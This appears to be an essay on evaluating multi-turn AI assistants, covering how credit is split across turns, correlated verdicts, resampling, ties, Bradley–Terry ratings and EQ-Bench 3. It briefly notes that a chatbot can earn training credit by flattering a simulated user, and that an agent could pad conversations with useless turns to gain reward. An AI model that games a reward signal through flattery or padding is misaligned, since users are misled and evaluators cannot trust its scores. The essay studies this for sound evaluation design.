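This can work because similar replies appear in many conversations. Suppose conversations that open with a clarifying question win 73% of the time against conversations that are otherwise equally good. The program will then learn to score the question about one point higher than the reply it replaced, without any judge having to decide at turn 1 whether asking was a good idea.

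But the verdicts may not contain enough information to divide the credit. If the assistant asks which museum the user means, it can give a better answer at the next turn. When the question and the better answer always occur together, the program could give the whole point to either one and predict the same verdicts. An evaluator who wants to know which reply made the difference needs some conversations in which only one of the two occurs.

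Another difficulty is that each verdict covers many replies. Christiano and colleagues' workers judged a pair of clips in three to five seconds, so they could supply hundreds of comparisons in an hour. A verdict on two 20-turn conversations takes far longer and has to serve as feedback on 40 replies. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% and prevents one careless answer from having too much influence. This assumption seems at least as necessary for long transcripts.

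The formula has its own combining rule. It adds up the values of the replies with equal weights, so a good reply at turn 1 counts as much as a good reply at turn 20. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes people don't care when things happen in a clip, and that other weights would also be reasonable. The formula can express the worst-turn rule only if a dangerous reply gets a value so low that no number of good replies could make up for it.

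People don't seem to judge by the sum alone. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared clips in which the steps had the same total value and found that people's choices still depended on where each clip started and ended. *SP3O* (2026) observes that most work on learning from preferences has nevertheless assumed that people judge by the sum. In its example, an agent has to reach a goal, and people prefer a clip in which it moves towards the goal to one in which it moves away, even if its average distance from the goal is the same. The same can happen when a script stops after a fixed number of turns. Two assistants may have written equally good replies, but if one has almost finished booking a flight and the other has just started again, most judges will prefer the first.

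The sum is still common. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that must get past obstacles, and also asks people to label the reason for each choice. Reasons could help with conversations too, because a judge who writes "A forgot that the user is vegetarian" indicates which replies should lose credit.

Another approach judges only the finished conversation, so there are no turn verdicts to add up. Shani and colleagues used it to train a small language model as a teacher, with a second model playing the student. For comparison, they trained another teacher on turn verdicts. A judge made these by choosing between two replies to the same history based on their likely effect on the rest of the conversation. With models of 3 billion parameters, the teacher trained on whole conversations won 82% of comparisons with the one trained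 on turns. With models of 770 million parameters, it won only 55%. A version that learned directly which of two conversations was better, without scoring either, beat the turn-trained teacher in 95% of comparisons with the larger models and 72% with the smaller ones.

These results favour whole-conversation verdicts, but the judge in the tests was Gemini Ultra, the same model whose preferences the teachers had been trained on. The results show which kind of training scored best with that judge, but they don't show whether students would have learned more.

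### Dividing the credit

The crudest way to value a turn is to give every reply the verdict on its whole conversation. In the example with scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, if the judge prefers B, all five of A's replies count as worse, although four were better. *RTPO* (2026) explains why comparing many conversations doesn't fully solve this. By turn k, conversations that began with the same request may have reached very different points, so the final score mixes the effect of the reply at turn k with the effects of everything before it and chance events after it.

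Comparing replies to exactly the same history would remove the first of these influences, but the number of conversations would grow too fast. If an assistant writes three replies at each turn and the evaluator continues from all of them, five turns produce 3⁵ = 243 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional-support chatbots, avoids this branching. It gives each turn credit for both its immediate effect and the quality of what follows.

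Other methods score each turn by the progress it makes. *EIBench* (2026) simulates a user whose emotional state changes after every reply, and in training a reply earns credit if it leaves the user less upset or more willing to talk. *TRACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools, giving each turn credit for bringing the agent closer to the right answer. These credits add up to a total that depends only on where the conversation starts and ends, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless turns.

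Credit of this kind is only as accurate as the measure of progress it is based on. If the simulated user in *EIBench* cheers up whenever the chatbot is flattering, flattering replies will earn credit. The benchmark uses these turn scores only for training and ranks chatbots by the overall result of the conversation, which is a sensible approach for other evaluations too.

A language model can also directly divide a conversation's overall rating among its turns. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used recordings of video calls between strangers, averaging 31 minutes. After each call, the participants rated how positive they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and one participant's rating, and told it to score each of the other speaker's remarks so that the scores added up to that rating. In a second version, the model also received descriptions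 of the listener's voice and facial expressions.

Those descriptions sometimes changed the result. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the question's score was neutral or slightly positive with only the transcript, but clearly negative when the listener's reactions were included. A reader of a text conversation can't see such reactions and may credit an assistant for a friendly question that the user disliked.

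The researchers then trained small models to predict the scores. They report that the models' totals came much closer to people's ratings than those of earlier methods. But a correct total doesn't prove that each remark got the right score, because dividing the rating equally among all the remarks would also give a correct total. On a more direct test, the transcript-only version didn't give higher scores to remarks that the listener reacted to with a positive expression.

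The scores did have some practical value. The researchers used them to train the chatbot Llama 2, then asked people which of several models they would want to talk to again. People chose the original model 16.3% of the time, the version trained on transcript scores 20.0%, and the version trained with the listener's reactions 21.3%. They chose a version trained with an earlier method, which used hand-written rules to interpret reactions, 23.3% of the time. The researchers trained each version only once, so the order of the three trained versions is uncertain.

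### Labels for both turns and conversations

The most direct way to study how turns relate to the whole conversation is to have people judge both. In INTERMT, Chen and colleagues did this for conversations that mix text and images. Language models started from 15,604 opening questions and wrote the user's follow-ups and several possible replies at each turn, which produced 52,600 conversations. People rated each turn on four qualities, such as the clarity of the text and its fit with earlier turns, then rated the whole conversation on five others, including whether the assistant completed the user's task. The dataset contains 32,459 sets of human preferences.

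Chen and colleagues found that an assistant could write plausible replies that scored well individually while drifting away from what the user wanted and leaving out important steps. None of the six combining rules would account for a missing step if no turn verdict reflected it.

Chen and colleagues trained one kind of judge on pairs of replies to the same history and another on pairs of whole conversations with the same opening question. The turn-level preferences were easier to learn. Each kind of judge could partly predict the other kind of preference, but the one trained on whole conversations predicted turn preferences better than the one trained on turns predicted whole-conversation preferences. A combining rule works in the harder direction, from turns to the whole conversation. The researchers think the difference arises because preferences about whole conversations reflect stable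 tastes, while preferences about single turns depend more on the moment.

General-purpose models judged this material poorly. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people's choices in 50% to 54% of comparisons between turns and 51% to 55% of comparisons between whole conversations. Guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models judge turns better than whole conversations. The models' direct choices don't support this, but their separate scores do, since they correlated with people's scores at 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for conversations.

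No rule for combining verdicts this weak can improve their accuracy much. Suppose one assistant is better at all five turns and the judge picks it 54% of the time at each turn, with independent errors. The majority of the five verdicts will be right only 57% of the time, and less often if the errors have a common cause.

The models did much better at identifying the step that met the user's need, with the best scoring 4.38 out of 5 when its answers were compared with ones written by people. The successful models tended to assess each turn and then draw an overall conclusion, while the others gave more general answers. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern without testing its cause, but it suggests that, instead of applying a fixed formula, an evaluator can have the judge write a note on each turn and then use the notes to decide which assistant won. A judge that has noted why A's last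 reply scored 2 can treat a dangerous dose differently from a recommendation for a film the user has already seen.

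## From conversation preferences to a ranking of assistants

How evaluators combine verdicts from many pairs of conversations can change which assistant ranks first and make a lead look far more certain than it is.

### Counting turns or conversations

Suppose a judge picks a winner for each turn in three pairs of conversations. The first pair has ten turns, and assistant A wins nine of them. The other two pairs have two turns each, and assistant B wins all four.

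| What the evaluator counts | A's result |
|---|---|
| All turns, pooled | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| A's share of the turns in each conversation, averaged | (90% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 30% |
| Conversations won by a majority of turns | 1 of 3 (33%) |

A leads on pooled turns only because one long conversation supplies ten of the 14 verdicts.

The pooled figure estimates how often A gives the better reply on a randomly chosen turn. That suits a developer who wants to know how often replies go wrong, or a service where every turn is a separate request. The other two figures weight every conversation equally, which suits the more common case where a conversation is one person with one task, and a traveller who needs two turns matters as much as one who needs ten. With fixed user turns, the script writer also decides how long each conversation is, so adding one very long script can change which assistant wins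 on the pooled figure.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they test a treatment on whole groups of patients, such as everyone treated at a hospital. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* distinguishes an average over patients from an average that gives every group equal weight. For a simple difference between treatments, the two averages differ when the benefit depends on group size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, add that a method may estimate one average correctly but be biased for the other. In the example above, A does well in the long conversation and badly in the short ones. An evaluator can check for this pattern by calculating the win rate separately for short and long conversations.

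### Turns that depend on one another

One early mistake, or a style the judge likes, can decide the verdicts on several turns in the same conversation. These verdicts are therefore not independent, and each additional one partly repeats those before it.

Suppose each conversation has m turns, and the verdicts on any two of them have correlation ρ. If one verdict has variance v, the average of m independent verdicts has variance v/m. With correlated verdicts, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns adds a covariance of ρv, and the variance of the average becomes

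(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing the number of verdicts by the factor in square brackets gives the number of independent verdicts that would carry the same information. With 100 conversations of six turns and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The 600 verdicts are equivalent to about 171 independent ones, and the standard error of a win rate near 50% rises from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. A 55% win rate would look clearly better than chance with the smaller standard error but not with the larger one.

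Making conversations longer helps little. If those 100 conversations had 60 turns each, the 6,000 verdicts would be worth only about 197 independent ones. A conversation of any length is worth at most 1/ρ independent verdicts, which is two in this case, so it is better to spend the budget on more conversations than on more turns.

A ρ of 0.5 is high but plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for tests whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats all questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each problem in ten languages, and 1.10 on a second reading test. Given the average size of the groups, these ratios imply ρ values of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

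Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied actual conversations, 202 of them with 11,639 turns. The study measured 66 properties of the text and how strongly each was correlated between neighbouring turns. The correlation was only 0.06 for how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next, but 0.93 for running totals, which carry everything forward. To estimate the equivalent number of independent turns, Schessl uses

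n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is now the correlation between neighbouring turns and fades as turns get further apart. For running totals, the 11,639 turns are worth about 435.

Schessl then looked for links between these properties and signs of manipulation. When every turn counted as independent, 81 links were significant. After correction, 47 remained, a loss of 42%. I would treat that percentage with caution, because the paper also reports losses of 14% for properties with little memory and 33% for the rest, and no average of those two can be 42%. The conversations also came from only five users. Still, the general warning against treating turns as independent is sound, and 26 of about 30 recent papers Schessl surveyed had made no correction.

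None of those properties was a judge's preference, so evaluators should estimate ρ from their own verdicts or avoid having to estimate it.

### Resampling and pairing

The usual way to avoid it is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the evaluator had collected different conversations. From 100 pairs of conversations, the evaluator draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. All the turns of a drawn pair stay together. The evaluator calculates the win rate for this set and repeats the process, 2,000 times in Schessl's case. The middle 95% of these win rates is the confidence interval.

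The three pairs from the beginning show why each conversation's turns must stay together in resampling. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three pairs with replacement. In eight of them the long conversation is missing and A wins 0% of the turns, while in one it appears three times and A wins 90%. The interval is therefore 0% to 90%. Resampling single turns as if they were independent would give about 39% to 89%, which understates how much the result depends on one conversation.

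If the evaluator runs each script several times, they should draw whole scripts, each with all its runs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats repeated answers to one question the same way.

Resampling can't make up for a small test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas, including those for grouped questions, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. It proposes a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ. The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are only a few groups. The size of the test depends on the number of conversations, so 20 conversations of 30 turns each are still a small test.

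Sending both assistants the same user messages makes the comparison more precise. Some scripts are hard for everybody, and if the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each script, that shared difficulty cancels. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two assistants' scores across scripts. If both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 100 scripts, the standard error is 0.21 points when the evaluator ignores the pairing. With r = 0.5 it falls to 0.15, a gain that would otherwise require twice as many scripts. (Miller's own example puts the reduction in variance at a third for this correlation, but the formula gives a half.)

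When a judge reads both conversations and picks a winner, each verdict is already a paired difference, so the evaluator can analyse the verdicts directly. For more than two assistants, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method with a model that gives each group of related questions its own difficulty. That model assumes the questions are equally correlated in every group, so resampling is safer if some conversations are much more repetitive than others.

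### Ties, swapped orders and several judges

Suppose we compare 100 conversations from each of two assistants, A and B, with those of a third assistant, C. A wins 40, loses 20 and ties 40. B wins 55, loses 40 and ties 5.

| Treatment of ties | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ties out | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Count a tie as no win | 40.0% | 55.0% |

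A ranks above B under the first two rules and below it under the third, which penalises A for often tying with C. Leaving ties out measures only who wins when the judge sees a difference, and it makes a small lead look large. Counting a tie as half a win is the best default because it uses every comparison and the two sides' win rates add up to 100%. When the evaluator compares only two assistants, the first two rules always give the same winner.

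Reporting wins, losses and ties separately is still useful. In SEAL Showdown, Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model, whether the user marked both replies as good or both as bad. That makes sense for a ranking, but a company deciding whether to release an assistant would want to know whether the tied replies were good or bad.

If an LLM judge reads each pair of conversations in both orders, the evaluator should combine the two verdicts into one result before counting wins, and record a tie if they disagree. If the judge also gives probabilities, the evaluator can average them instead. A 90% chance that A is better in one order and a 40% chance in the other average to 0.65, which keeps more information than a tie. With either method, 100 pairs judged in both orders count as 100 results, not 200. The evaluator should also report how many ties came from disagreement between the orders,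 because those ties show a problem with the judge and give little information about the assistants.

Using several judges per pair raises the same issue. If three judges read each of 100 pairs and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.6, the factor from earlier is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so their 300 verdicts carry as much information as about 136 independent ones. Averaging the three verdicts on each pair, then resampling whole pairs, accounts for this correlation automatically. The average also keeps the margin, which a majority vote discards.

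### The Bradley–Terry model

With several assistants, a table of win rates is hard to read as a ranking, especially if some pairs have met more often than others. Most leaderboards use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each assistant i a strength β_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j))).

Only the difference between two strengths matters, so the evaluator can fix one of them at any value. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Leaderboards usually convert them to Elo points, the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

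P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 70 of 100. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, and B's odds against C are about 2.33 to 1. This model multiplies the two odds to predict A's odds against C, which gives 3.5 to 1, or a win rate of 78%. If A and C have never been compared directly, the 95% interval for that win rate is about 66% to 86%.

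Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 70 of 100. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the fitted strengths only approximate them.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 57% |
| B beats C | 70% | 67% |
| A beats C | 70% | 73% |

With C fixed at 1000 Elo points, B's rating is 1123 and A's is 1172. Each observed figure has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a 3-point gap between a predicted and an observed figure is no reason to reject the model.

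The model can handle missing comparisons as long as a chain of results connects every assistant to every other. RankJudge (Tang et al.) relies on this, so judges can be rated on the same scale after seeing different subsets of the test. With only two assistants, the model adds nothing, because the difference in strength is just their win rate on a different scale.

The basic rating model's main assumption is that one number describes an assistant against every opponent and in every kind of conversation. If A is better at planning trips and B is better at comforting people, their ratings depend on how many scripts of each kind the test contains. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows that Elo-type ratings are sensitive to redundant data for this reason. Adding 50 near-copies of a travel script would raise A's rating without adding new information. The model also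 treats verdicts as independent, but verdicts from the same conversation may be related, so its confidence intervals should come from resampling whole conversations.

Assistants with close ratings may not differ in quality. When Scale AI ranks a model, it counts a rival as ahead only if the lead is larger than the confidence intervals allow. Four models shared third place under this rule in September 2025. Testing every pair of assistants also tends to produce some significant leads by chance. Ten assistants make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* offers Holm's correction for this. It sorts the pairs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the first at 5%/45, the second at 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first pair that is not significant.

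### Preferences that run in a circle

Bradley–Terry strengths can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge can produce one without making any mistake, for example if it prefers whichever assistant does better on at least two of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Following instructions | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

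A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and instructions, and C beats A on instructions and clarity.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles in AlpacaEval, a test that compares replies to single instructions. GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of replies in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Its preferences formed a circle on about 4% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the figure was always between 21% and 23%, barely better than the 25% expected if coin flips decided the three comparisons.

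Position bias caused some of the inconsistencies. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer of them than picking an order at random, but some remained even when every verdict was the same in both orders. Letting the judge call ties produced more inconsistencies, though part of that increase may be harmless. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the judge can reasonably call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C, because only that gap is large enough to notice.

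Circular preferences on single instructions, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, mostly disappeared in the averages. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three whose overall win rates formed a circle when they judged each pair of responses in both orders. Smaller inconsistencies still affected rankings that compare every model with a single baseline, as AlpacaEval usually does.

| | Against Llama 3 70B | Against Claude 3 Opus |
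|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 68% |

GPT-4o ranked higher with the first baseline and GPT-4-Turbo with the second, but the two tied when the judge compared them directly. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

Even a perfectly consistent judge would produce some reshuffling, because chance alone can reverse the order of models that are 1 point apart. The experiment shows that comparing models against a single baseline can't reliably rank those with close scores, but not how much of the instability comes from circular preferences.

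Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into ratings. They checked this ranking, and one made by comparing each model with a single baseline, against the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. With a correction for reply length, the single-baseline ranking disagreed with the human votes on the order of 17 of the 190 pairs of models, and the round robin disagreed on 13. Without the correction, the figures were 35 and 30, so correcting for length helped much more than using a round robin.

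A full round robin requires many comparisons, so the researchers also tested a smaller tournament that places a new model by matching it with models of similar strength. It needs about log₂(M) opponents instead of M and gave nearly the same ranking. An evaluator choosing between only two assistants can avoid the problem by comparing them directly instead of against a common baseline.

### From transcripts to ratings in EQ-Bench 3

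Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench 3 (2025) applies these methods to whole transcripts. It tests emotional intelligence, mostly through role-plays of situations such as a relationship conflict or trouble at work. The model must describe what it and the other people think and feel before replying, and afterwards it reviews its own performance. In other scenarios, it analyses a transcript.

Most of EQ-Bench's 45 scenarios use prewritten user messages over three turns, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. *EIBench* also reports 45 scenarios for EQ-Bench and no simulated user. In a scripted scenario, a model therefore gets the next angry message even if its first reply would have settled the argument.

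An LLM judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, then assesses the transcripts in two ways. It can score a single transcript from 0 to 100, which costs about $1.50 per run. For the main ranking, it compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better on each criterion, and by how much. EQ-Bench's leaderboard page lists eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the model supported or challenged the person as the scene required.

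The program narrows down the new model's rank by picking a few opponents at a time instead of running a full round robin. This costs $10 to $20 in judging. A rating system then combines the margins from all these comparisons. The system is TrueSkill according to the project's documentation, but Bradley–Terry according to the leaderboard page. TrueSkill is similar to Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

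To limit length bias, the program cuts long outputs short before the judge compares them. This stops a model from winning by writing more, but it can also remove the best part of a reply if that comes at the end. The separate scores usually use the full text, so length can still affect them. Scale AI instead adds the difference in length to its Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j + γ × difference in length))).

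The data determine γ, so nothing has to be cut. But if longer replies win partly because they are more helpful, this correction also removes some real differences in quality.

Neither the documentation nor the leaderboard page describes how EQ-Bench handles the order of the two transcripts. Anyone who reuses the program should check that it judges each pair in both orders, particularly when comparing models with similar scores.

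The documentation includes a sample comparison of two models made by Mistral. Mistral Medium 3 gets 1273 points and Mistral Large 1127. On the usual Elo scale, the 146-point gap means Medium should win about 70% of comparisons. However, Medium was also the judge, so self-preference may have contributed to its win.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. Each rating has a standard error of 18.1 points, so the standard error of the gap between two ratings can be at most about 36. It would have been about 56 if each of the 45 scenarios had produced one independent win or loss. The standard error could be smaller because margins of victory contain more information than wins and losses alone. But it could also be too small because the system treated several criteria for one pair of transcripts as separate evidence. Resampling the 45 scenarios, while keeping all the verdicts on each one together,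 would show whether the smaller standard error is justified.
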